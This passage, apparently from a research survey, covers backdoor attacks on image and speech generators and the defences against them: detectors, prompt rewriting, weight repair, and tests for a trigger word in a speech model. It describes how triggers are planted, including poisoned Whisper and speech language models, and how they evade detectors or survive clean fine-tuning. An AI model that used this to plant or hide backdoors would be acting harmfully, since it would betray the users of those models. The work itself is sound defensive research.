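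The semantic attack has no fixed trigger word. Any wording of the idea of a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden triggers it, and it succeeded on every test prompt. NaviT2I and UFID flagged these prompts about as often as they flagged prompts on a clean model. The attack also evades T2IShield by making the model draw several related objects, which spreads out the model's attention. When Chen and colleagues limited the target to a single object, T2IShield caught 100% of the triggered prompts, while UFID caught only 15.7%.

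The false alarms on the clean model would be a serious problem in practice, because a service that refused every prompt UFID flagged would turn away almost a fifth of requests even if its model had no backdoor.

### Learning what normal generation looks like

A more general approach is to learn how a generator normally behaves and flag anything else. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, published such a method in September 2026. It works as follows:

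1. Run ordinary prompts through the model. At every denoising step, record four descriptors each for the attention maps, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise.
2. Train a network to predict how these descriptors will change by the next step.
3. For a new prompt, compute the squared prediction error at each step, average it over short windows of steps and keep the highest average.
4. Flag the prompt if this score is far above the scores of ordinary prompts.

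The method needs no examples of attacks. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives each method's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5. STEDF, another recent detector, looks for patterns that backdoors leave in the weights and over the denoising steps. MasqLoRA hides a backdoor in an add-on file, and STEBA is a faster way of planting one.

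| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | Normal dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.5% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 62.5% | 85.3% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1% | 81.3% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Rickrolling | 62.0% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| STEBA | 52.7% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |

The method is much more accurate when it combines all three groups of descriptors. On BadT2I, it was right 99% of the time with all three, but only 63.5% with attention maps alone and 58.7% with predicted noise alone. It worked best in the middle of the denoising process, because the trigger has had little effect in the early steps and normal pictures also change a lot in the late steps.

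To locate the trigger, the method replaces each word in turn with words that carry little meaning and checks whether the score falls. It identified the whole trigger in 98.8% of prompts when the trigger was a single token, and in 89.2% when it was a sentence. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a newer architecture, its detection accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID, which did worse than guessing.

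Some of these results conflict with Chen and colleagues' figures. NaviT2I must have flagged at least 89.6% of the triggered EvilEdit prompts to be right on 94.8% of all the EvilEdit prompts, but Chen and colleagues found that it flagged 22.2%. T2IShield must have caught at least 69.6% of the triggered BadT2I prompts in Li's test, compared with 13.6% in Chen's. The two papers used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. The lower figure is easier to believe for T2IShield on EvilEdit, because Lin and colleagues did not find the attention pattern that T2IShield needs.

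Half the prompts in Li's test contained a trigger. Triggers would be rarer in practice, so most flagged prompts would probably be clean, as with the filters for captioned images. Li and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out the semantic attack, which would be a harder test than a fixed trigger word.

### Rewriting the prompt

A defender can also rewrite every prompt to break any trigger it contains, without first detecting one. Replacing words with synonyms isn't enough, because a backdoor often affects words with similar meanings. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made the generator draw a zebra for "beautiful cat", and it still drew a zebra when they changed the phrase to "pretty neko".

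PEPPER has a language model replace phrases in the prompt with ones that differ in meaning but should look similar in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". It also adds small details that fit the scene, because many backdoors work less well in long prompts. PEPPER reduced the attack success rate of an EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "mb pen" to zero, while replacing every word with a synonym left it at 100% and ordinary paraphrasing left it at 99%.

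Chew and colleagues then compared PEPPER with T2IShield and UFID on captions from a standard dataset. Two backdoors made by textual inversion still succeeded 48% and 53% of the time against T2IShield and 37% and 21% of the time against UFID, but never against PEPPER. PEPPER also stopped Rickrolling completely. The EvilEdit results in this comparison show little, because that attack already failed on long captions without any defence.

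PEPPER did badly against VillanDiffusion with the trigger "latte coffee", and the attack still worked 73% of the time. Chew and colleagues note that a wide range of related phrases can also activate such backdoors, so the rewritten prompt may still be too close to the trigger. UFID stopped this attack entirely because the attack produces the same picture every time. With UFID and PEPPER together, GPT-4o detected the attacker's target in at most 3% of cases for each of the nine triggers.

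The rewriting also changes what users get, and someone who asks for a latte may not be satisfied with a different drink that looks similar. PEPPER's FID scores ranged from about 32 to 43, compared with 23 to 38 for T2IShield, which suggests somewhat lower image quality. The backdoor also stays in the model, so anyone who runs the model without PEPPER can still trigger it.

### Removing the backdoor from the weights

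Elijah can use a recovered trigger to repair the model by retraining it to treat noise containing the trigger like ordinary noise. It uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference so that normal behaviour doesn't change. An and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning did not remove these backdoors.

Lin and colleagues tested this repair on four attacks that use noise triggers. They also tested two defences for prompts on the "latte coffee" version of VillanDiffusion. T2IShield edits the trigger to behave like an empty string, and a simple second defence replaces words with synonyms. All five attacks aim to produce a fixed picture. A larger error means the output is further from the attacker's picture, so larger errors and lower FID scores are better.

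| Attack | Defence | Error before | Error after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| InviBackdoor | Elijah | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | T2IShield | 0.001 | 0.161 | 28.8 | 64.6 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | Synonyms | 0.001 | 0.081 | 28.8 | 138.8 |

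Elijah works well on BadDiffusion. It has little effect on TrojDiff, as Mo and colleagues' criticism would predict, and its repair makes the model's ordinary pictures noticeably worse. InviBackdoor uses a faint trigger that the attacker computes to be hard to see. Against this attack, Elijah's repair greatly improves the ordinary pictures but leaves the backdoor intact, so a defender who checked only image quality would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

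Lin and colleagues also tested the two prompt defences on attacks that replace a dog with a cat. T2IShield reduced the success rate of all five attacks to zero. But subtracting the reported changes from the starting values shows that accuracy on ordinary prompts also fell to zero, from between 71% and 84%. These results are not evidence of a successful repair, because either the repaired models could no longer draw what users asked for or something went wrong in the evaluation.

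Synonyms left the models' accuracy on ordinary prompts almost unchanged but gave mixed protection. They reduced the success rate of a textual inversion backdoor from 88.7% to 40% and that of EvilEdit from 61.1% to 45%, but BadT2I's success rate rose from 40.3% to 83.3%. BadT2I's trigger is an invisible character, which has no synonym.

A repair that stops the trigger from working can still leave other damage. Chen and Zhu argue that defences such as T2IShield don't undo the changes a text-encoder backdoor causes to nearby prompts that don't contain the trigger. The damage depends on the target. For a backdoor that blurs pictures, prompts related to the target shifted 3.2 times as far as unrelated ones, but for one that draws a dog, they shifted only 1.5 times as far.

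A defender who has not recovered the trigger can continue training the model on its own normal outputs, hoping it forgets the backdoor. Rawat and colleagues recommend this for GANs. It is less promising for the semantic attack, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on clean data.

### What carried over from classifiers

Defenders of generators have kept much of the general approach of classifier defences, but have had to change what they measure.

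| Approach | Measured in a classifier | Measured in an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the trigger | The smallest change that forces a label | A shift in the predicted noise |
| Test for stability | Whether the label stays the same | Whether the pictures stay similar |
| Inspect activations | Differences among examples with one label | Attention maps, the effect of each word, changes between steps |
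| Prune neurons | Accuracy and attack success | Image quality, fit to the prompt and attack success |

The measurements used to find backdoors in image generators are less general than those used for classifiers. Every backdoor in a classifier has to produce a label, so an unusually stable label is suspicious whatever the attacker wants. In a generator, unusually similar pictures reveal a backdoor that produces a fixed picture, but not one that puts a Nike logo on a boy's shirt. A detector that learns the generator's normal behaviour should depend less on what the backdoor is meant to produce, although an attacker could try to train a backdoor that keeps the recorded descriptors normal.

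Pruning seems to need the least change, since it removes the neurons a backdoor uses and does not depend on labels. Lin and colleagues found that a few neurons in a BadDiffusion model react much more strongly to triggered noise than to clean noise, as happens in backdoored classifiers. In a Stable Diffusion model with a prompt trigger, neurons reacted more similarly to triggered and clean prompts at first and differed more clearly only in later steps, so it may be harder to choose which neurons to remove.

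Deciding when to stop pruning is also harder with a generator. With a classifier, a defender can prune until accuracy starts to fall, but Rawat and colleagues note that generators have no equally clear measure. When Chen and colleagues pruned 30% of the model with the semantic backdoor, the attack still worked 97% of the time. Pruning 50% stopped it completely, but the FID rose from 23.8 to 47.5 and the pictures matched ordinary prompts much less well.

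## Testing and repairing a text-to-speech model

Someone who downloads a finished text-to-speech model can choose the text and the reference voice, measure the recordings it produces and retrain its weights. A transcript does not determine the voice, speed, pitch, emotion, pronunciation or pauses, so each of these needs its own check.

### What each measurement would miss

| Property | Instrument | What it would miss |
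|---|---|---|
| Words | Word errors in the output of speech recognition | The right words in a sleepy or hostile tone |
| Pronunciation | A recogniser that outputs speech sounds instead of words | A changed tone with normal pronunciation |
| Voice | Similarity between the speaker vectors of the output and the reference | A changed tone in the right voice |
| Speed | Length of the recording | A sneer at normal speed |
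| Pauses | A program that matches each word to its place in the audio | Odd delivery within words |
| Pitch | Average and range of the voice's fundamental frequency | A whisper, which has no clear pitch |
| Emotion | An emotion classifier | Any tone without a label, such as sarcasm |
| Naturalness | A program that predicts listener ratings | A natural-sounding recording in the wrong tone |

Speech recognition can also use context to guess unclear words, so it may write down the right word when the recording slightly garbles it.

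Speaker similarity can reveal large changes in a voice. When Zhang and colleagues gave the voice-cloning model F5-TTS a clean speech sample, the output had a similarity of 0.885 to the original speaker. With a sample protected by SafeSpeech, the similarity was 0.094. A backdoor could shift the voice much less. Scores also differ between speaker recognition networks, so a tester has to calibrate the network on pairs of real recordings, some by the same speaker and some by different speakers.

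Emotion is harder to measure. *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that recognised six acted emotions with only 61% accuracy. Another model in the paper scored 69% on the dataset it was trained on but only 7% on a different one, below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. Such a classifier could also do badly on synthetic speech.

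The speech recognisers used to test a text-to-speech model can also have backdoors. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the speech recognition model Whisper to output "I am hacked" whenever a chosen actor speaks, using two minutes of the actor's real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. The attack worked on 90% of new recordings of one actor and 50% to 68% for four others, and random speakers rarely triggered it. Because the training data included cloned speech, a cloned voice would probably activate the backdoor too. A tester using such a copy of Whisper could mistake its errors for the speech generator's, so comparing two unrelated recognisers is safer.

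### Changing one word at a time

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can adapt the comparison that Suri and colleagues used to score their drowsy "Amazon" voice, which holds the sentence and the reference voice fixed and changes one word. For speed, let $L(x,s,w)$ be the length of sentence $x$ in voice $s$ when the changed word is $w$. The difference between the suspected trigger and $m$ other words is

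$$d = \log L(x,s,w) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{w'} \log L(x,s,w').$$

A value of 0.18 means the recording is about 20% longer than usual. The same comparison works for pitch, speaker similarity or an emotion score.

A tester can detect a strong backdoor with very few recordings. Suppose the tester records five sentences, each with "Amazon" and with four other brands, and compares the lengths of the clips. If the brand makes no difference, the probability that the Amazon version is the longest all five times is $0.2^5$, or one in 3,125. With the 98.7% success rate that Suri and colleagues measured, the Amazon version would be the longest all five times in about 94% of tests. The test needs 25 clips, or 75 seconds of audio if each lasts three seconds.

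Some words take longer to say, so the tester should leave the changed word out of the measurement, or run the same test on a clean model and subtract the result. The second option is easy if the suspect model is a modified version of a public one, because the original can serve as the clean model.

The trigger could also be in the reference recording. Krčo and colleagues show that a person's voice can activate a backdoor in speech recognition, and an attacker might be able to do the same in a voice-cloning model. To test for this, a defender would keep the text fixed and change the voice.

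### The cost of an unknown trigger

If the defender does not suspect a particular word, every word is a candidate. The table gives rough estimates, not published results. It assumes a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 40 three-second clips per candidate (four sentences, each in ten voices). Each word's clips also serve as a comparison for the other words.

| Search | Candidates | Clips | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
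| One suspected word | 1 | 25 | 75 seconds |
| Every word | 20,000 | 800,000 | About 670 hours |
| Every pair of words | About 200 million | 8 billion | About 760 years |

Searching the single words is feasible. A model that generates speech ten times faster than real time would need about 67 hours on one processor. A program can measure the recordings, so nobody has to listen to them.

Testing in two rounds would require fewer clips. Suppose the length of a sentence varies by 10% from run to run and the trigger slows speech by 20%. With only four clips per word, the average has a standard error of 5%, so the trigger would be four standard errors above normal. If the tester keeps the slowest 5% of words, the trigger will be among them about 99% of the time. Testing those 1,000 words again with 40 clips each brings the total to about 100 hours. A weaker effect would need more clips in the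 first round.

This method cannot search pairs of words. A search of single words might still find one word of a two-word trigger, because each word can have some effect on its own, as with the image generator that drew female professors.

A word list can also miss triggers. An ordinary dictionary might not include "Amazon" as a brand name, for example. The list would also omit invisible characters, unusual sentence structures and described scenes, all of which have served as triggers in image generators.

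A gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts a trial trigger in the direction that most increases its effect, would take less computation than trying every word. But the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that ordinary gradient methods can't learn text triggers, because text is made of separate symbols. An attacker may also put the trigger in different places in the text, or plant several triggers in one model.

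### How a backdoor spreads through a speech language model

After finding a backdoor, the defender needs to know which part of the model to repair. The closest evidence comes from speech language models, which take speech and a written instruction as input and answer in text. Fortier and colleagues studied one with three trainable parts. An encoder turns the recording into features, a connector converts the features into a form the language model can use, and small add-ons called adapters adjust the language model, whose own weights stay fixed.

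For emotion recognition, they mixed a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second into 8.3% of the training recordings and labelled those recordings "angry". For transcription, they took 5% of the recordings, repeated the click throughout each one, and replaced its transcript with "This is a malicious sentence." They then varied which parts learned from the poisoned data.

| How they built the model | Attack success, transcription | Attack success, emotion |
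|---|---|---|
| All three parts trained on poisoned data | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 95.9% | 100% |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 59.0% | 95.9% |
| Only the adapters trained on poisoned data | 0% | 49.6% |
| Poisoned encoder reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0% | 99.9% |
| Poisoned connector reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
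| Poisoned adapters reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder is the most dangerous part to reuse, at least for emotion. The rates for a reused connector or reused adapters are close to that of a clean model, which wrongly labels 13.8% of recordings as angry.

A reused encoder probably carries over the emotion backdoor because clean data contains angry speech. If the encoder turns a click into features that resemble anger, training on clean data teaches the new parts to label those features "angry". The malicious sentence never appears in clean data, so the new parts don't learn to write it. By the same reasoning, a reused part of a speech generator might carry over a sleepy tone more easily than a fixed phrase, if the clean recordings include some sleepy speech.

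### How far clean data removes a backdoor

Fortier and colleagues then tried to repair the model that had the reused encoder by training it further on clean data. Krčo and colleagues did the same with Whisper and with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio.

In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) tested this repair on speech enhancement models, which remove noise from recordings. These models are closer to text-to-speech because they output audio. Zhou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pairs so that the models would return silence when the input was already clean. They then trained two of the models, CMGAN and SEMamba, further with 20% clean data.

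| Model | Clean data for the repair | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech language model, top 15 encoder layers | Original collection | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| Speech language model, whole encoder | Original collection | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Speech language model, whole encoder | New collection | 99.9% | 20.6% |
| Whisper, two actors | Unrelated speech | 55.4%, 66.4% | 2.3%, 0% |
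| Qwen2.5-Omni, two actors | Unrelated speech | 41.8%, 50.9% | 19.2%, 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, two actors | Speech that includes the actor | 41.8%, 50.9% | 0%, 0% |
| CMGAN, two datasets | 20% clean data | 99.4%, 100% | 84.7%, 100% |
| SEMamba, two datasets | 20% clean data | 99.3%, 100% | 98.2%, 99.9% |

The repair with the new collection had a high cost, because the model's accuracy on the original emotion recordings fell to 23%.

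The fall to 19.1% needs confirmation. The poisoned training had changed only the top 15 of the encoder's 24 layers, yet retraining those same layers on clean data had almost no effect. Changing the lower layers may disrupt the signal the upper ones rely on. But Fortier and colleagues also report identical attack success and accuracy, 19.12% and 69.15%, for the model with the reused connector, so one of the results may be a copying error.

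The Qwen results suggest that clean data removes a backdoor best when it pairs the trigger with the correct behaviour. Speech from other people in the same collection removed the backdoor almost completely for one actor but left it at 30.2% for the other. Adding correctly transcribed recordings of each actor removed it for both.

This may also explain why Zhou and colleagues' repair failed. Speech enhancement models normally train on noisy inputs, so the extra training probably included few clean ones. A defender could add pairs in which the same clean recording is both input and target, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. Their backdoor would be easy to find, since anyone who runs a clean recording through the model gets silence.

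The equivalent repair for the drowsy voice would be to train the model on normally spoken sentences that contain "Amazon". A defender who doesn't know the trigger could use recordings with as many different words and names as possible, though a rare trigger might still work.

### How text-to-speech differs

In the speech language model and Whisper, the trigger is a sound and the planted behaviour is a label or a text, whereas in the drowsy-voice attack the trigger is text and the planted behaviour is a property of the sound. The speech encoder's role in the first case therefore doesn't show which part of a text-to-speech system to repair. In Confucius4-TTS, for example, the speaker encoder never receives the text, so it can't respond to a word. A backdoor triggered by "Amazon" would more likely be in the main model, which turns text into speech tokens.

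A defender who has a clean version of the system could replace one part at a time with the clean copy and repeat the word test. The slowdown should disappear when the poisoned part is replaced. This method requires that the clean parts still work with the others after the attacker's training.

Success is also harder to define than for a classifier, which either outputs "angry" or doesn't, because a repaired voice might still be slightly slow. The defender should record how much longer the Amazon clip is than the others, not only whether it is the longest. The repaired model must then pass the checks for voice, word errors and naturalness on ordinary sentences.

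### Image defences that could be tried on speech

I know of no published test of a defence on a text-to-speech or voice-conversion model with a planted backdoor. Suri and colleagues propose safeguards for leaderboards but do not repair their poisoned model. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses* (2025) tests text-to-speech defences against perturbed reference recordings given to a working model, not against poisoned training.

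Cao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Watermarking for Audio Generation Diffusion Models*, planted a backdoor in another audio generator, a diffusion model that speaks the digits from zero to nine, so that the model's owner could prove that a copy was theirs. When they mixed an inaudible 10 Hz sound into the model's starting noise, it said "six" in 85.6% of cases, while its ordinary output was about as good as a clean model's. With larger, more detailed spectrograms, the trigger worked less than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues did not try to remove the backdoor, but they suggest that differences in the denoising process could reveal one.

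Elijah, the method that recovers noise triggers from image generators, might find this kind of trigger. It would need a different final check, because the current one relies on outputs being nearly identical, and recordings of "six" in many voices are not. A tester could instead transcribe the outputs and look for one word that appears too often. An and colleagues also use a set of clean models to decide what counts as suspicious, so a defender would need several clean speech generators. The method would not find a trigger in the text.

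*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an image model's noise predictions stay consistent from step to step, then corrects the steps where they don't. On average, this stopped 98.5% of triggered samples across five attacks. A defender could try this method on speech generators that use diffusion throughout. In a system such as Confucius4-TTS, however, the main model generates the tokens before the flow-matching network starts, and the number of tokens largely determines how long the speech lasts. The drowsy pace would already be set by then, so the defender would have to look for abnormal token predictions instead.

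Another possible repair is to combine the poisoned weights with those of a clean model. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) tested this on language models that accept audio, along with a filter that removes everything except speech. Better protection greatly reduced accuracy, which fell below 15% for Qwen-2.5-Omni. For text-to-speech, the filter would be useless against a trigger word, but mixing weights is possible whenever the clean original is public.

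Changing the prompt is the hardest method to transfer to speech. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes an image generator draw a dog when asked for a "beautiful car". Misspelling the phrase as "beautful car" reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, and the model still drew a car. A speech generator might read the misspelling aloud, and the defender can't replace a word like "Amazon" with a synonym because the user wants to hear that word. The defender would need a new spelling with the same pronunciation. Even that would fail if the system converts text to speech sounds before passing it to the network, because both spellings would produce the same input.
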